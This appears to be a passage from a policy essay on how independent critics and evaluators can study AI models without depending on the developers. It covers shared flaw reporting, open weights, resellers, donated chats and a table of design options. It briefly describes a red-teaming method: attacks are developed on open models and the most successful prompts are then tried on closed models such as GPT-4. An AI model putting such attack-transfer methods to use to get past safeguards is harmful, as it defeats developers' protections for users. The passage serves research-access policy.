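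The main benefit of a shared system for critics would be that companies no longer controlled when they could publish. OpenAI and Anthropic now each decide when someone who used their programme may publish a security flaw. A shared system could set one embargo for every company, after which the researcher could publish whether or not the company had fixed the problem. Under the EU's Code of Practice, for example, signatories can normally make the evaluators it covers wait no more than 30 business days to publish.

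A shared system would also keep a dated record outside the company. If a researcher reported a flaw and lost their account two days later, the record would show the order of events. It wouldn't prove retaliation, because the company might have suspended the account over prompts in the report that broke its rules. But a coordinator with hundreds of reports could compare how often each company suspended people after they reported flaws, which no individual researcher can do.

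The system would need protection against false and trivial reports, especially since AI can write them easily. Anthropic already requires a working demonstration for its bounty and rejects theoretical reports from automated scanners. These rules are reasonable, but somebody other than the company should apply them to reports the company would prefer to dismiss.

### Research without permission

Some research can be done without an agreement with the company that made the model. Open weights are the most reliable means of access for this, since the developer can't suspend or degrade a downloaded copy, though the model's licence still applies.

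Findings about open models carry over to closed ones unevenly. An attack that works on an open model may also work on a closed one, as some of the nonsense strings did on GPT-4, although they rarely worked on Claude 2. A method for detecting a hidden behaviour may also carry over. The rate of a behaviour generally doesn't, because each company trains and filters its models differently. If an open model gives harmful medical advice once in 1,000 answers, researchers have a reason to test ChatGPT, but they can't assume it does so at the same rate.

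Some abilities also appear only in the strongest models. One researcher told Bucknall and Trager about wanting to study variable binding, the ability to keep track of which value belongs to which name. The best open models of 2023 couldn't do it reliably, and the researcher didn't have enough access to the closed models that could.

Researchers can develop an attack on an open model and then try it on a closed one. If they generated 30,000 prompts on the open model and sent only the 300 most successful to the closed one, those 300 tests would cost about $7 at the short-answer price used earlier. This saves money but does less to protect the researchers' account, because Anthropic acts on the share of an organisation's prompts that break its rules, and nearly all of the 300 would break them.

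Most researchers don't have the hardware to run the largest open models, but public computing facilities can run the models for them. The developer then has no say in who uses the model or what they publish. Critics depend on the facility instead, which may have its own priorities but has less reason to protect a company's reputation. Public programmes are less useful when they pass on donated credits for closed models, because the donors can set the topics, as they did in the US pilot.

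Cloud resellers give critics a useful backup way to reach closed models, but not real independence from the developer. Amazon sells access to Claude and Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, both through their own accounts, so someone who lost an account with the developer might still have one with the reseller. Marcus and Southen tested OpenAI's image model through Microsoft's Bing. But resellers' customers generally have to follow the developer's usage policy, and resellers have a commercial reason to cooperate with the developer. A reseller may also add its own filters, so an unusual refusal could come from either company.

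Researchers can also ask users to donate their conversations, which provides some of the usage data that companies keep private. Harrington and Vermeulen recommend this crowdsourcing because it doesn't depend on the developer. For WildChat, a 2024 dataset, researchers collected about a million conversations by offering a free chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's models, to users who agreed to share their transcripts. The researchers still needed API access to run the chatbot, so OpenAI could have stopped the collection, though it couldn't have taken back the transcripts.

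Asking people to export their own chat histories and send them in is safer, because a company can't block an export as easily as Facebook blocked the New York University team's accounts. But volunteers may differ from typical users and can leave out embarrassing chats, and people write about friends and patients who haven't agreed to share anything. Harrington and Vermeulen recommend strict privacy controls and perhaps vetting for researchers who handle usage data. Researchers could still use donated chats to learn things they can't learn by prompting a model, such as what lonely people ask a chatbot for.

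### Testing the designs on four cases

The table shows how each design would work when a company refuses someone access, suspends them after criticism, secretly gives them a weaker model, or narrows the subject an invited evaluator may study.

| Design | Refusal at admission | Suspension after criticism | Silent degradation | Narrowed scope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal safe harbour | No help | Prevents a lawsuit, not a suspension | No help | No help |
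| Technical safe harbour | Helps if outsiders review proposals | Strong help, if the researcher followed the rules | Forbids it, but can't detect it | No help |
| Published criteria and independent appeals | Some help; the critic gets a reason and a second opinion | Some help, after a delay | No help unless the researcher notices | Some help, if appeals cover scope |
| Admission by an outside body | Strong help | Strong help, if the company can't suspend people alone | Some help; the body can compare accounts | Strong help, if the body sets the scope |
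| Shared flaw reporting | No help | Some help; creates dated evidence | Some help; others can try to repeat the result | No help |
| Open weights | Solves it for that model | Solves it for that model | Solves it for that model | Mostly solves it; training data may stay secret |
| Cloud reseller | Some help | Some help | Some help, as a comparison | No help |

A company's refusal to grant access is the easiest problem to fix. An outside body with its own API keys could have given Marcus and Davis access in 2020, regardless of OpenAI's opinion of them. Today they could buy an account themselves, so an outside body would matter most for deciding who gets free credits, unfiltered models and access before release.

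The technical safe harbour is aimed at cases like Southen's, but the version from Longpre and colleagues might not have protected him. He posted his pictures almost immediately, whereas their rules require researchers to report a flaw and then usually wait 90 days before publishing. The wait makes sense for a jailbreak that criminals could copy, but much less for evidence that an image generator reproduces films, because publishing that evidence doesn't put users in danger. A safe harbour for critics should therefore require the wait only for flaws that others could exploit to cause harm. Otherwise, a company could use the rules to delay any embarrassing finding.

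Silent degradation is the hardest problem for almost every design to handle, because nobody appeals against something they haven't noticed. An outside body could look for it by sending the same tasks through a known critic's account and through an account bought by someone the company doesn't know. To detect the fall from 80% to 74% in the earlier example, it would need about 770 answers from each account, which would cost roughly $37 in total for short answers or $6,200 for long tasks. The body could afford to run this test regularly with short answers and occasionally with long tasks.

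Comparing the answers given to two accounts can reveal only a downgrade aimed at particular people. Claude Fable 5's hidden limits applied to a type of request, so both accounts would have received the same weakened answers. To find a limit like that, testers need an unrestricted version of the model or an honest description from the company of what it does to each request. Harrington and Vermeulen ask companies to disclose changes to filters as well as models. They cite image generators from OpenAI and Google that added text to users' prompts to make pictures of people more diverse. A company could label each answer with the model and filters it used. It could still lie, but making a false statement to customers is riskier than keeping quiet.

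Safe harbours wouldn't help Apollo Research in its dispute with OpenAI over how much Apollo can examine. Longpre and colleagues designed theirs for models already on the market, and Apollo's problem is that OpenAI decides which internal records to share. An outside body could help by writing the questions, and listing the records needed to answer them, before the company chose an evaluator. The company could still refuse to hand over a record, but the request would be public, and the company couldn't shorten the list by choosing a more accommodating evaluator.

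Giving evaluators access to trade secrets and unreleased models would require more of companies than any other change here. They are unlikely to agree to it unless a regulator, an insurer or a large customer insists. For example, if an insurer refused to cover a model without answers to a fixed list of questions, the evaluator would have bargaining power that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.
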